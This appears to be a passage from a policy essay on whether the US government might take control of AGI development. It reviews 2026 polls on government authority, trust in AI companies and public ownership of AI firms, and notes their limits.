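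Gradual control is easier to achieve but harder to forecast. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* argues that existing laws seem sufficient for the US government to take control of AGI, and that informal monitoring and steering could grow as AGI comes closer. The legal claim looks less certain now that a court has blocked part of the government's campaign against Anthropic. The essay also describes large advantages and disadvantages of government control for alignment, so it doesn't treat the government's ability to take control as a reason to do so.

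### What Americans tell pollsters

Most polls cover regulation, and very few cover who should develop AI. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) comes closest, with questions on trust, final authority and public ownership of stock. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a question on whether the government has regulated AI enough. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covers a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. All three polls surveyed American adults.

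| Poll | Sample and date | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | 1,690 people, 18–19 June 2026 | Who should generally have the final say in safety disputes? | Government 49%, AI companies 15%, not sure 35% |
| Verasight | The same people | "Who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe?" | US government 30%, Anthropic 14%, not familiar enough to say 56% |
| Verasight | The same people | Should the federal government have authority to block an AI system "found to pose a risk"? | Support 81%, oppose 19% |
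| Verasight | Two groups, of 841 and 849 | Should AI companies have to transfer 50% of their stock to a publicly owned fund? | Support 64% when the question named Senator Sanders, 69% when it said "a Senator" |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,320 people, 16 June–19 July 2026 | Has the government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | Too little 68%, about right 22%, too much 8% |
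| Los Angeles Times (AP-NORC) | Published October 2026 | How fast is AI developing? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |

Most Americans want the government to have more authority over AI companies. In Annenberg's survey, 58% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats said the government had regulated too little. But they don't necessarily trust the people now in office. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI.

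The answers on trust are less informative. The question concerned a particular dispute over one of Anthropic's models, probably the government's restriction of Fable 5 that month, and more than half of respondents didn't know enough about it to choose. Only 51% had heard of Claude, so many were comparing the government with a company they didn't know. Verasight had also just asked respondents how concerned they were about dangers ranging from biological weapons to AI that nobody can shut down, which may have made them more supportive of government authority.

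The most quoted result is the 69% support for public ownership, reported in Stanciuc's *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (2026) and repeated in Financial Express' *Tech layoffs are surging*. That figure comes only from the 849 people whose question mentioned "a Senator" rather than naming Sanders. Support was five points lower among those who saw his name, a difference that could be due to chance. Even when the question named him, 48% of Republicans supported the proposal (Verasight, 2026).

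That support may be shallow. Respondents had to choose a side because this question had no "not sure" option. When Verasight offered that option on other questions about AI companies and the government, 33% to 56% chose it. Only 21% to 24% strongly supported the transfer. The question also didn't specify whether shareholders would be compensated or whether the fund's shares would carry voting rights.

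Pollsters have asked less about full public ownership. The People's Policy Project's *Popularist Public Ownership* (2026) reports that far more Democratic voters supported public ownership and operation of AI than opposed it in a September poll. The essay gives no percentage for AI, although it mentions majorities for healthcare, the electrical grid and railways. Its author commissioned the poll and wants Democrats to campaign on nationalisation. The result still casts some doubt on several workshop participants' view that the political climate rules out a takeover, but the poll left out Republicans and independents.

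No recent survey appears to ask AI researchers whether companies or governments should develop frontier AI. In a 2019 survey, machine-learning researchers had the most trust in international and scientific organisations to shape AI in the public interest, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and little in national militaries. That survey predates ChatGPT, and many of the people who now build frontier models had not yet entered the field. The workshop's policy experts estimated what the government would do, not what it should do, so their estimates can't substitute for a survey of researchers.

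Popular support also doesn't show that Sanders's fund would work. Schena (2026) warns that creating it would require many hard choices. For example, the research organisation Windfall Trust, quoted in Financial Express, says that a fund meant to earn the best return for citizens might need to buy shares in a foreign AI company, while one meant to build national AI capacity would have to invest at home.

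The reasons for a government project may matter more than how many people want one. Workshop participants thought fear of China was one of the main things that could lead to such a project. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. A government project meant mainly to beat China might therefore lack the caution that voters wanted from government control.
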